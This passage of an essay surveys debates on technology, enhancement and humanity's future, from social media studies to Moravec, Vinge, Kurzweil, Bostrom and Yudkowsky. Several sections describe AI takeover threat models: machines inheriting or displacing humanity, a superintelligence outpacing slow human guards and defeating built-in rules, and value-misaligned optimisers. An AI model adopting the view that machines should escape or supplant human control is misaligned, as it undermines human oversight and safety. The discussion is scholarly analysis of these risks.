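The latest World Happiness Report, an annual survey of how people in different countries rate their lives, came out in March 2026 and focused on social media. Gallup's summary of *The World Happiness Report* (2026) states that more countries have gained than lost happiness since 2006–2010, and that people under 25 are happier in most countries than they were twenty years ago. But the happiness of young North Americans and Western Europeans has dropped sharply over the past 15 years (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026, *Executive summary*). The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all ranked between 122nd and 133rd of 136 countries for the change in happiness among under-25s,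 according to figures NewsNote quotes in *2026 world happiness report links heavy social media use to lower wellbeing*.

Young people elsewhere use social media about as much, and their happiness has not fallen relative to that of adults. Social media alone therefore cannot explain the decline. It could still be part of the cause if it does more damage in some places, such as those where young people already spend less time with their families. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch argue in their chapter of the *World Happiness Report 2026* that social media is harming adolescents on a scale large enough to change the figures for whole populations. The effects found in the trials with American adults seem much too small for that, but the trials did not test 13-year-olds, and nobody in them gave up social media for a month together with their friends.

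The early history of Facebook provides a rare way round this problem. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached some American colleges well before others. *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, compared student health surveys from before and after Facebook arrived, using colleges that did not yet have it as a control. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook opened at their college. Because whole colleges gained access together, this figure includes the effect of having classmates on the site. The data come from a period when Facebook had no endless stream of short videos and students used it mostly on computers, so today's platforms could do more harm or less.

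Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues directly measured the pressure from other users in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). On average, American college students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks if their fellow students stayed on it, but would pay $28 to have everyone leave together, themselves included. For Instagram, the corresponding figures were $47 and $10. The students valued TikTok mainly because they didn't want to be the only ones without it.

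Students refused to give up TikTok for less than $59, yet many of them would have preferred that it did not exist. An economist who saw only the $59 would conclude that TikTok made their lives better. The students were in much the same position as Butler's manufacturers, who had to adopt each new engine because their competitors did. The manufacturers risked losing customers if they held out, and the students risked losing company.

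## Machine heirs, enhancement and human nature, 1988 to 2014

The trials of social media and chatbots tested technologies that leave their users much as they were. From the late 1980s, several scientists and inventors predicted technologies that would rebuild people or produce machines to replace them. Some welcomed this and others wanted to prevent it. They argued partly about happiness, but mostly about whether anyone recognisably human would remain.

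### Moravec's children of the mind

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children* in 1988. He expected machines to match human intelligence within about forty years and then work on improving themselves. A description of the book on the Social Science Research Council's website refers to an imagined "wonderful postbiological future" in which human minds might take part.

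Moravec complained that a person's genes outlive her but most of what she has learned does not. "Too many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us", he wrote, in a passage that organism.earth reproduces. *Mind Children* describes an operation that would prevent this. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, measures a thin layer of brain cells and writes a program that behaves the same way. The patient presses a button to switch between the cells and the program. If she notices no difference, the surgeon removes the cells and repeats the process with the next layer, until her skull is empty and the program is running in a machine.

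Moravec thought the patient would survive, because he took a person to be a pattern of activity and not the material that carries it. Pressing the button cannot establish that she survives, because an accurate program would report noticing no difference whether or not she had. The same program could also run on two machines at once, which gives anyone who thinks there can be only one of her a reason to refuse the operation.

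*Why the future doesn't need us*, by the computer designer Bill Joy (2000), quotes Moravec's argument that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people who kept their biological bodies could not afford to live. A worker cannot charge more for a job than it costs to have a robot do it. If that cost falls below the price of her food, her wages no longer keep her alive, though people who own robots may live very well. Moravec compared humans to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. He thought taxes on the robot industries could support people "in high style" for perhaps a long while, and in his *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec* he promised arrangements for a comfortable life in a fully automated economy.

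The comparison with the marsupials is imperfect, because the opossums survived and spread north, and because humans can levy taxes. But the taxes would work only while people controlled machines much cleverer than themselves, and Moravec expected the machines to succeed humanity in the end, which he called inheritance. In *Robot* (1999), where he moved his date for human-level machines to 2040, he described them as "children of our minds" who would share our goals and values. In a review, Rasmus quotes Moravec's statement in *Mind Children* that what awaits is "not oblivion". Brad Leithauser titled his review *No Loyalty to DNA*, which fairly summarizes how little biological descent mattered to Moravec.

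His two forecasts are hard to reconcile. Machines that shared human goals would presumably not price people out of food. If only taxes stop them, they have not inherited the goal that matters most to those people. Later writers still built on his comparison of machines to children when they argued for replacing humanity.

### Vinge and Kurzweil on the end of the human era

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularised the term "singularity" for the change he expected superhuman intelligence to bring. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, he predicted that people would be able to create such intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. It might be a computer, a network, a person closely linked to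 a computer, or a biologically improved human.

His argument starts from one that the British statistician I. J. Good had made in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Whether this runs away depends on how quickly the design work gets harder. Suppose a machine's ability is I and the machine improves itself at the rate

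rate of improvement = Iᵏ.

If k is above 1, ability grows without limit in a finite time. If k equals 1, it grows exponentially, and if k is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Vinge relied on the steady improvement of computer hardware and on analogies with evolution, neither of which gives a value for k. He also described the alternative, in which nobody could automate the design of very complex machines. Progress would then level off, and people would live in a golden age with powerful computers that never "woke up".

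Good had called the first such machine the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge thought it would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by guards who think a million times more slowly than they do, so that the prisoner gets a year of thought in 32 seconds of the guards' time. This took Wiener's worry about machines too fast to correct to its limit. Vinge also expected strict built-in rules to fail, because they would make a machine less able than its rivals, and he thought laws against building such a machine would only ensure that someone else built it first.

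In Vinge's worst case, humanity dies out, or minds equal to ours serve as parts of larger ones, each doing a single task with a dedication that would now put them in a mental hospital. In his best case, people become their own successors, and those who prefer to stay as they are are treated kindly. Nobody would have to die. But a mind that never grew would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years, and a mind that kept growing might look back and feel nothing for the person it had been. Vinge admitted that from one angle his best case was a lot like his worst. He called his own technological optimism rampant, yet he described how people could lose what they hoped to preserve even if the technology succeeded completely.

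Ray Kurzweil, who invented the first reading machine for the blind, was less troubled. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that a computer would pass for a human in conversation by 2029, and that people would merge with their machines by about 2045. Microscopic devices would repair their bodies and extend their brains until most of their thinking was no longer biological. He held that these people would still be human because he thought the essence of humanity was its drive to go beyond its limits. By defining humanity this way, he settled the question in advance, without showing whether the human species or a human way of life would survive.

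Kurzweil wanted people to be free to refuse enhancement. But in an imaginary conversation quoted in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (Verdoux, 2009), he warns Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker, that if Ludd stays biological, "you won't be around for very long to influence the debate". People who refuse would soon lose their say in how everyone lives, so they would face more pressure than a student whose friends are all on TikTok.

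### Joy's case for giving up knowledge

Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998 and read part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before publication. A passage about dependence on machines troubled him most. In it, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until the system is too complicated for anyone to run and switching it off would amount to suicide. If a humane elite keeps control, it may look after everyone else so thoroughly that they are happy but not free, like domestic animals. Joy then found that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people. He thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning, most of which Butler had published in 1872.

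When Joy raised such fears with Danny Hillis, another computer designer, Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. He may well have been right, but domestic animals are also used to their condition, so getting used to the changes would not show that they were good for people.

Joy most feared technologies that can copy themselves, such as engineered germs and microscopic robots, because they can multiply after release, while a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and large facilities, whereas he thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would soon let small groups do comparable damage with knowledge alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people are able to start a lethal epidemic, and each has a one in ten million chance of doing so in any year. Nearly all of them will never start one, but the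 chance of at least one epidemic is about 10 per cent in a year and 63 per cent in ten years.

Joy considered defences and rejected them. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed a sort of immune system for the planet, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous ones. Joy objected that it might attack the living things it was meant to protect. He concluded that people should practise "relinquishment", limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His precedent was biological weapons. The United States gave up developing them without conditions, and the treaty of 1972 followed.

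The precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound, since the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for the next two decades. He admitted that inspection would be even harder for technologies with large commercial uses, because companies would have to open their laboratories.

Citing the Dalai Lama, Joy also wrote that neither material progress nor the pursuit of knowledge is the key to happiness, and asked why people should risk total destruction for more of both. Surveys of income and happiness in rich countries give this some support. His argument is much less persuasive to someone with a fatal illness that genetic research might cure, and Joy himself expected such research to provide treatments for most diseases.

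Kurzweil (2000) answered in *Promise and Peril* that these technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course. "Inevitable" was too strong, since the breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, had not come by 2020, though Joy had thought it quite likely within twenty years. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how organisations use technology, accused Joy of tunnel vision because he had predicted how the machines would develop but left out how societies would respond to them.

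### Garreau's three scenarios

The journalist Joel Garreau included that response in his book *Radical Evolution* (2005). In his "Heaven" scenario, which he associated with Kurzweil, accelerating technology conquers disease and poverty. In "Hell", which he associated with Joy, the same acceleration puts terrible powers into the wrong hands and may end in extinction. In "Prevail", which drew on the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, people muddle through. Garreau measured progress in this scenario by how well people connect rather than by how fast their machines run. He also thought humanity might divide into the Enhanced; the Naturals, who could have enhancements but decline them; and the Rest, who cannot get them.

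In both Heaven and Hell, growing technical power determines what happens to people. "Prevail" is more than a midpoint between them, because people keep changing course in ways that nobody can predict from that growth. The history of nuclear weapons partly supports this view, since governments repeatedly pulled back from nuclear war. But a record of muddling through can contain only successes, because nobody would survive a final failure to record it. Muddling through also takes time, which Vinge expected people to lack.

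### Who holds the power over heredity

C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, had attacked the idea of mastering human nature long before anyone could edit a gene. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943) he argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is always the power of some people over others. His examples were aeroplanes and radios, which their owners can withhold from other people or use to bomb and deceive them, and contraceptives, which let each generation decide whether the next will exist.

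Lewis then applied the point to heredity and education, arguing that a generation that shapes its descendants reduces their power to shape themselves. One generation will eventually do this more thoroughly than any other, and a few planners within it will decide what everyone afterwards is like. Because these planners will have chosen to redesign conscience, they cannot consult it about how to do so, and will have only their natural impulses to guide them. Lewis concluded that humanity's final conquest of nature would leave nature in control of humanity.

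The last steps of Lewis's argument are the weakest. A planner who can alter other people's consciences still has her own and may act on it. Lewis also assumed that a central authority would make the changes and that nobody could undo them. Jonas, too, assumed the changes would be irreversible when he warned of "the future bondage of the living to the dead". Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher and leading transhumanist, quoted this warning in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) and replied that descendants with better technology could reverse whatever they disliked, including an improvement in their intelligence or health. He wanted individuals and parents to make the choices so that would-be world controllers could not.

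This reply works for a gene that affects the liver, but less well for one that affects what a person wants. Someone whose parents made her docile might be able to undo it but never want to. Parents also face pressure even when the choice is left to them. If every couple picks a taller child to give it an advantage, all the children end up taller and none has an advantage over the others.

Habermas objected to the genetic design of children even when the designers mean well. In *The Future of Human Nature*, which appeared in English in 2003, he wrote that a grown woman can challenge and reject the way her parents raised her, but she cannot do the same with the genes they chose. If she knows that they selected her traits to suit their own preferences, she may no longer see herself as the sole author of her life, or as their equal. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, because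 he thought the future person's consent could be presumed.

Bostrom answered that a child whose genes had been selected would have exactly as much choice as if she had received the same genes by chance, and more if the genes gave her wider abilities. He recalled that people in the 1970s had wrongly predicted that children conceived by in vitro fertilisation would suffer severe psychological damage when they learned of their origin. He also wrote that nobody would ban playing Mozart to pregnant women on the grounds that a child might feel her parents had programmed her musical gift.

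These points answer the claim that design would narrow the child's life. Habermas was also concerned with the relation between the designer and the person designed, which would exist however many options she had. Yet parents already create something like it when they choose a child's first language, which she can't undo any more than she can change her genes. Habermas only wrote that "we cannot rule out" a harmful effect, and that is true of nearly any decision about a child.

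### Whether human nature sets a limit

Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher who chaired President George W. Bush's council on bioethics, defended human limits for their own sake. In a 2001 essay on immortality, he argued that people take their lives seriously, love particular people and show courage partly because they know they will die. He asked whether professional tennis players would really enjoy playing a quarter more games. Elsewhere he urged respect for "the special gift that is our own given nature" and warned that complete technical mastery of that nature would inevitably turn man into a contented cow, as in *Brave New World*.

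If Kass is right about death, some limit on life matters, but the present limit need not be the right one. French life expectancy has more than doubled since Condorcet's time, and the French have not obviously become less serious. Bostrom pointed out that some of nature's gifts are harmful, including cancer and dementia, and that human nature has produced murderers and torturers. He added that the stunted citizens of *Brave New World* are the opposite of enhanced, so the novel has little bearing on people who want to become more capable.

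The American philosopher Allen Buchanan developed the point about good and bad gifts in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011). Human nature, understood as the dispositions that most people share, includes both sympathy and a readiness to despise outsiders. If a trait deserves protection because it is natural, both of these do. Anyone who would protect only sympathy is relying on some other standard. To object to a change in human nature, a person therefore has to explain what would be lost and why it was good.

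One could add that good and bad traits are so tangled that nobody can remove one without damaging the other. A drug that made people less aggressive might also make them slower to protest against injustice. Buchanan treated this as a factual question to settle case by case, since biologists find some traits closely linked and others fairly independent. His argument rules out a general ban based on human nature alone, but it still allows plenty of caution about a particular change that nobody understands well, especially one that children would inherit.

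### Equal rights among unequal beings

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights depend on something all human beings share. When a person's class, colour, beauty and intelligence are set aside, he held, an essential quality remains that entitles her to a basic level of respect. He called this quality "Factor X", which he thought lay in the combination of human reason, emotion, language and social feeling and could not be reduced to any one of them. If engineers altered that combination in some people, nobody could be sure who still counted as an equal. Fukuyama's objection would therefore stand even if every enhanced person were delighted with the result. He wanted regulators to permit therapy and restrict enhancement.

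George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, who specialised in law and bioethics, expected a new species created by inheritable genetic changes to regard ordinary humans as fit for slavery or slaughter, and ordinary humans to consider attacking first. Because they feared this violence, they proposed treating such changes as crimes against humanity.

Bostrom distinguished dignity as moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as excellence, which people have to very different degrees. He saw no reason why posthumans could not have both. He noted that Western societies had extended full moral status to women, to men without property and to non-white people without taking it from anyone else. He also doubted that humanity would split in two, since a continuum of differently modified people seemed likelier. He added that the tallest 90 per cent of the population could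 already unite to enslave the rest but do not.

Neither comparison quite fits. Women always had the capacities that men denied they had, whereas posthumans really would have greater capacities than humans. Tall people have no common interest in attacking short people, whom they need as doctors, soldiers and spouses, but a small group of vastly more able beings might not need anyone else. Bostrom conceded that anyone creating a being able to take over the planet would have to ensure that it had humane inclinations. He also wrote that the programmer of a superintelligent machine should have to make a strong case that launching it was safer than not launching it.

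Buchanan answered Fukuyama without relying on history, arguing that moral status works like a threshold. Any being that can give and respond to reasons is a person, and a cleverer person has no stronger right to life, just as a professor has no stronger right to life than a porter. Agar disagreed. He argued that people rank above mice and use them in medical research, so beings might exist who rank above people and could justifiably sacrifice a few people in an emergency. He thought it would be wrong to create such beings. Nobody has shown that a higher moral status exists, but in practice the treatment of unenhanced people would depend on whether enhanced people believed it did.

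Critics also challenged Bostrom's later account of dignity as a quality. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* complains that he borrowed from the philosopher Aurel Kolnai but did not address the passages in which Kolnai warned against just such a posthuman world.

### Agar's defence of moderate enhancement

Agar, who based his doubts about future happiness on what people grow up with, takes a position between the two camps in *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). He accepts much of what he calls *moderate* enhancement, which raises an ability to a level within or close to what humans can already reach, but rejects *radical* enhancement, which raises it far beyond that level. He does not claim that human nature is sacred.

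Agar's argument depends on two ways of valuing an ability. The first is by its results. If the purpose is to get a letter to a town 42 kilometres away, a faster carrier is always better, so a van beats a runner. The second is by what people find in the activity itself. Spectators enjoy a marathon because they can imagine, however dimly, what the runners are going through. If a rebuilt athlete covered the distance in five minutes, spectators might be astonished, but they would no longer understand the effort. By this second measure, increasing an ability adds value up to a point and then reduces it. He thinks people can usually get the results they want from external machines, as astronomers do with telescopes, without rebuilding themselves.

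He adds that radical enhancement may change a person's values so deeply that her later approval proves little. In the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, aliens replace people with emotionless copies, who assure the remaining humans that they will be glad once they have been replaced too. Even if the copies are sincere, their assurance gives the humans no reason to accept replacement.

A hypothetical violist, Ruth, plays every Thursday in a string quartet with three old friends. One treatment would restore her hearing, steady her hands and let her learn new pieces as quickly as a gifted professional. She would get more from the music, and so would her friends. A second treatment would multiply her memory and attention a thousandfold. Within a month Beethoven's quartets would bore her, and an evening with her friends would be like an evening with toddlers. She would make music with others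 like herself that no unaltered human could follow, and she would truthfully say that she had never been happier.

The second treatment would destroy two of the best things in Ruth's life by her present standards, but by the standards she would have afterwards, refusing it would have been a waste. Agar thinks she is entitled to rely on her present standards. An obvious objection is that a child of seven could refuse to grow up on the same ground, since adults care little for children's games. But most people who grow up still love their parents and remember their childhood with some feeling, whereas Ruth would lose interest in her friends. The argument against a treatment would be much weaker if it left the friendships intact.

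Ruth's reason does not apply to everyone. A man with advanced dementia is already losing his friends and his music, so he has little left to lose through radical enhancement. Her reason would also be weaker if all four players had the treatment together, because they might remain friends even though they lost Beethoven.

A child enhanced before birth would not share this reason. She would never have loved the quartets, and would miss them no more than Ruth misses the pleasures of a chimpanzee. She could even use Agar's argument to refuse a treatment that made her like Ruth. Her parents might have a reason not to create her, since most people want children they can understand, but that reason concerns what is good for the parents. Agar largely accepts this. His view, which he calls species-relativism, is that members of one species may rightly value experiences that have no value for members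 of another. The argument gives many present humans good grounds for declining radical enhancement, but it does not show that posthuman lives would be worse, or that Ruth may stop a stranger from choosing one.

Agar also predicted that people who no longer aged would be too frightened to drive. If a car journey carried a one in ten million chance of death, it would reduce expected life by about two minutes for someone with forty years left, and by about 53 minutes for someone with a thousand years left. The second driver's expected loss is larger, but it is the same fraction of her remaining life, so her greater fear would be reasonable only if the extra centuries were worth nearly as much to her as the first few decades. Kass, who thought additional years would add little, could not consistently use this argument.

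### Verdoux's pessimistic transhumanism

Verdoux argued that people can support enhancement without believing in progress, although most transhumanists have believed in progress and most of its critics have opposed enhancement. He denied that history shows overall improvement and expected the future to be dangerous, but still wanted people to develop enhancement technologies as soon as they prudently could.

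His case against progress has three parts. He first counted threats to the survival of intelligent life. He found one or two before 1945, chiefly an asteroid or comet, whereas Bostrom had since listed 23 categories, nearly all of them products of technology. The exact size of the increase means little, because anyone can lengthen such a list by dividing its entries, and four of Bostrom's categories are "something unforeseen". But people in 1900 had no means of destroying civilisation within hours, and that fact is harder to dismiss.

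Verdoux then accused believers in progress of counting the problems that technology solves while forgetting which of them it caused. Kurzweil had imagined "blue goo", tiny police robots that would protect the world from runaway "grey goo". Verdoux replied that if the robots worked, people would be about as safe as they had been before nanotechnology, but with more equipment and more anxiety. Freud's pessimist had made the same complaint about railways and telephones.

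Finally, Verdoux argued that Kurzweil measured progress from an unusually low starting point. Kurzweil compared the present with life "a couple of centuries ago", which he called short, brutish and full of disease. Verdoux quotes the anthropologist Mark Cohen, who wrote that European city dwellers of the fourteenth to eighteenth centuries may have been among the worst-fed and shortest-lived people in history. Cohen thought that health declined when people took up farming, and that for most people it did not recover until the nineteenth or twentieth century.

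This is good evidence against the idea that technology has steadily improved life since the Stone Age, but it does not show that people are no better off now than they were then. Life could have worsened for ten thousand years and then improved enough to more than make up the loss. In the hunter-gatherer societies studied by anthropologists, nearly half of all children died before adulthood, a far larger share than today. Cohen himself accepted that health had improved by the middle of the twentieth century, at least for the better-off in rich countries.

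Verdoux recommended transhumanism by eliminating the alternatives. He granted that it would make extinction more likely, but argued that each alternative would raise the risk further. Joy's relinquishment would drive research underground, where amateurs with dangerous tools would work without supervision, much as Prohibition produced illegal brewers. Fukuyama's policy of improving the world but not the human body would also drive research underground, and would leave the most dangerous technologies in use. A return to hunting and gathering would starve most of the world's population. Transhumanism would also produce cleverer people to deal with the dangers. Verdoux called his position "rational capitulationism".

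His argument works by elimination, so it is weakened by the obvious policies he leaves out. Governments could license certain experiments, restrict a few materials or slow the riskiest research without banning a whole field. A ban might also reduce the danger even if some people broke it, because a careless amateur in a garage usually has less money and equipment than a large laboratory. His hope for enhanced minds also conflicts with what he wrote about other technologies. If every powerful technology can do harm as well as good, so can greater intelligence, which would help someone who wanted to start an epidemic.

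Verdoux's conclusion may be wrong, but it is coherent. He shared the tragic standpoint's distrust of technology, but he supported the programme that most utopians favour because he feared the alternative more. He hoped to save intelligent life. If Agar is right about radical enhancement, though, the minds that survived might care as little for Ruth's Thursday evenings as she would have after the second treatment.

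## Competition, evolution and the survival of human values, 2004 to 2024

Verdoux hoped that enhanced people would keep intelligent life going. Bostrom had already asked, in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), whether intelligent life that survived and prospered would still contain anything worth caring about. In the scenario he describes, our descendants keep competing for resources, and the winners have less and less in them that anyone today would value. This could happen without a war, an epidemic or a revolt of the machines.

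Many people expect further evolution to produce something better than humans, because life on Earth began with single cells and has since produced octopuses, chimpanzees and humans. Bostrom called this the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. One reason to doubt it is that only intelligent creatures can look back over their own evolution, so they will always find a history that led to intelligence, however rare such histories are.

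The Panglossian view also equates complexity with value, but a tax code can be more complex than a string quartet without being better. Selection favours whatever leaves the most copies. Enjoyment presumably evolved because it helped our ancestors survive and have children, and it may stop helping once conditions change.

### Two futures without enjoyment

Both of Bostrom's scenarios involve uploads, minds that run as computer programs, like Moravec's patient after the operation. An upload could copy itself in minutes, and the copy would have all its skills and habits. Selection that takes thousands of generations in humans might then take only a few years in uploads.

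Suppose two uploaded accountants are equally able, but one spends her evenings listening to music while the other works. The second earns more, rents more computers and runs more copies of herself. If repetitive work pays best, nearly all minds will eventually be descended from accountants like her, and music, jokes and friendship will become rare. Bostrom called this scenario "All-Work-And-No-Fun".

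Bostrom considered a reason to hope that competition would preserve human wit and music. They may have evolved partly to advertise a good brain, much as a peacock's tail impresses peahens because a weak bird could not grow one. But he replied that uploads might find more efficient ways to prove their ability, such as letting an auditor inspect and certify them.

In his other scenario, the "Mindless Outsourcers", uploads replace parts of themselves. A specialist firm sells a module that does arithmetic faster than any upload can, so uploads that keep doing their own arithmetic lose business. Better modules for language and legal reasoning follow, and finally for planning. But if conscious experience depends on many abilities working together in one mind, at some point nobody is conscious any more, although output is higher than ever and nobody chose this result. In his book *Superintelligence*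 (2014), Bostrom compared such a society to "a Disneyland without children".

Nobody knows whether an efficient economy could run without conscious beings, because nobody knows what consciousness requires. If any system that plans flexibly and keeps track of itself is conscious, such an economy might be full of conscious beings, though we might not recognise them as persons. Bostrom claimed only that evolution offers no assurance that consciousness will survive. Whether the all-work future would be bad also depends on what well-being is. A desire theorist may struggle to fault it if selection has left only minds that want nothing except work.

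### A model of the takeover

A simple model shows how a small difference in growth could produce Bostrom's result. A society holds 100 units of resources. A hard-working type, which spends nothing on leisure, starts with 1 unit and increases its holdings by 2 per cent a year. Everyone else starts with 99 units, spends part of their income on enjoying themselves, and grows by 1 per cent. After *t* years the hard-working type has 1.02ᵗ units and the rest have 99 × 1.01ᵗ, so they are equal when

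(1.02 ÷ 1.01)ᵗ = 99, which gives t ≈ 466.

| Year | Hard-working type | Everyone else | Share of the hard-working type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 466 | about 10,200 | about 10,200 | 50% |
| 1,000 | about 398 million | about 2.1 million | 99.5% |

After ten years the hard-working type would hold only 1.1 per cent of the wealth, so hardly anyone would notice the change. After a thousand years the people who enjoy themselves would own a tiny share of the wealth, but they would be about 21,000 times richer than when they started. The world would also contain far more enjoyment than before, which is a gain if the total amount is what matters. Bostrom himself noted that a type can lose its share of the total without shrinking. The outcome is tragic only if resources are limited or the majority uses its position against the minority.

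Resources are limited, so suppose the society can never have more than 1,000 times what it started with. It reaches this limit in about year 565, when the people who enjoy themselves hold some 27,000 units. From then on, one type can gain only what the other loses. If the ratio between them keeps changing at the same rate, the people who enjoy themselves have about 520 units left in year 1,000 and fall below their original 99 in about year 1,170. Secure property rights could prevent this, since people who refuse to sell their land keep it, however fast their neighbours want to expand. That protection depends on the neighbours still respecting the law once they own nearly everything else.

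The model also assumes that hard-working people have only hard-working heirs, but human families cannot count on this. If 1 per cent of the hard-working type's resources passed each year to heirs who were not hard-working, its holdings would grow by a factor of 1.02 × 0.99, or 1.0098, slightly less than everyone else's 1.01, so it would never take over. Uploads would resemble their originals much more closely than children resemble their parents, which makes Bostrom's argument far more worrying when applied to uploads than to ordinary people.

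### The singleton

People who value leisure cannot solve this problem by protecting leisure only among themselves, because they would still fall behind everyone else. Bostrom's remedy was to change which way of life has the advantage. In the model, a tax of just under 1 per cent a year on the hard-working type's holdings would remove its advantage. But if even a hundredth of those holdings escaped the tax and kept growing at 2 per cent, the untaxed part would make up half of all resources by about year 935, less than five centuries later than the hard-working type would have reached that share with no tax.

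Bostrom therefore thought that under some conditions only a *singleton*, a single decision-making order at the highest level, could prevent competition from deciding the outcome. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone accepted and enforced. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) argued that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might never solve.

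People under a bad singleton, a single authority governing the whole world, could not flee to another country, as a dissident can today, or compare their government with others. A singleton strong enough to find and tax every fast-growing group could also find every dissident. Even a well-meaning singleton would have to decide which activities deserve protection, and it might preserve its founders' mistakes. If the most admired governments of 1800 had formed a singleton and fixed their values permanently, they would probably have preserved slavery and the subjection of women.

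Bostrom thought a singleton might have to form early, before groups that rejected it had spread into space beyond its reach. How early depends on the speed of selection. In the model, the hard-working type still has less than 3 per cent after a hundred years, so people would have time to watch and wait. If uploads doubled their numbers every month, waiting would be much more dangerous. Creating a permanent world authority would be about as irreversible as any step people could take, which is a strong reason not to take it on the basis of a speculative danger.

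### A universe that protects nobody

In "Beyond the Reach of God" (2008), the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded a research institute concerned with the dangers of artificial intelligence, argued against the feeling that some events are too terrible to happen. He grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family and lost his faith early, but later realised that he had gone on assuming everything would turn out all right.

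Yudkowsky's thought experiment uses the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. Each cell in a grid is either alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. These rules are enough to build a working computer, so Yudkowsky supposed that a large enough grid could contain beings who suffer. Whether a tyrant in that world tortures his subjects depends only on which cells are alive. Even God could not change what the rules mathematically imply, though a believer may expect God to interfere with any real computer that ran such a program.

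Yudkowsky thought that our own universe works the same way. Wiener had argued from the physics of entropy that progress is never secure, but Yudkowsky's point would hold even in a universe where energy never ran down. He aimed it mostly at atheists who had replaced God with something they thought could never fail them, such as democracy or technology. Someone who believes that technology has always done more good than harm still has no reason to think that a technology which reverses the balance is impossible.

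The laws of physics don't guarantee a good future, but they allow wonderful ones, so the lack of a guarantee doesn't tell us how likely a bad future is. Those laws also restrict tyrants, who have to build tanks before they can invade, which gives their neighbours time to notice. And people can add protection where physics supplies none, as they do when they fence off a railway line. Yudkowsky hoped that a superintelligent machine might one day make the reachable part of the universe fairer. He denied only that this would happen without human effort.

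### Whether human values are fragile

Effort would help only if people could pass on their values accurately enough. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future that does not inherit human morals in reliable detail will contain almost nothing of worth. He welcomed the idea of a civilisation of strange beings with pleasures he could not imagine, but he feared that a mind missing one part of human value would produce something dull.

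Yudkowsky gave three examples. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued the feelings of discovery and friendship, but not real discoveries and friends, might spend eternity feeling that it had helped a friend who did not exist. A machine that valued discovery but not experience might learn everything with nobody there to enjoy it.

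Whether such a loss is total depends on how the parts of value combine. Let novelty, contact with reality and conscious experience each have a score between 0 and 1. If the value of a future is the average of the three, losing one completely still leaves up to two-thirds. If it is their product,

value = novelty × contact with reality × experience,

a zero anywhere makes the whole thing worthless. The product seems right for experience, since novelty means little if nobody is there to find anything new. It is much less convincing for novelty. A hedonist would consider a single bliss repeated for ever an excellent future, and she has only one value to lose.

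If values are multiplied together, a small error in one can still leave most of the total intact. If novelty falls from 1 to 0.9, a future keeps 90 per cent of its value. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires something that drives a neglected value to zero, such as a very powerful machine that gives novelty no weight and gains a little of something else each time it reduces novelty. The standard example in *Value is Fragile* is a machine that turns the universe into paperclips. But neglected things do not always disappear. A reply to *On the fragility of values* points out that the modern world produces a great deal of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to.

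*On the fragility of values* locates the danger in how values are defined, not in how they are later used. Suppose a machine maximises the sum of two measures, a complete account of human values and a faulty one that leaves something out. It will accept a loss on the complete measure only if it gains at least as much on the faulty one. If the faulty measure can never rise by more than one unit, the complete measure can never fall by more than one unit, however powerful the machine is. Adding such a faulty measure to a complete one therefore does limited harm. Writing a complete measure is harder, and the father in "The Monkey's Paw" failed to specify even a much simpler wish completely. Philosophers later tried to work out how much value a nearly right future would keep.

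### Hanson on values that have always changed

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued with Yudkowsky for many years. In a comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, an article by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon about superhuman machines, Hanson (2012) objected that the dangers they described depend little on whether our descendants are artificial. He returned to the point in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025), after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He summarised their reasoning roughly as follows. Nobody can predict from a mind's training what it will want in new conditions, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or use contraception. Most things a mind might want would lead it to kill weaker creatures. Joy and other valuable states are rare, so an arbitrary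 mind is unlikely to have them.

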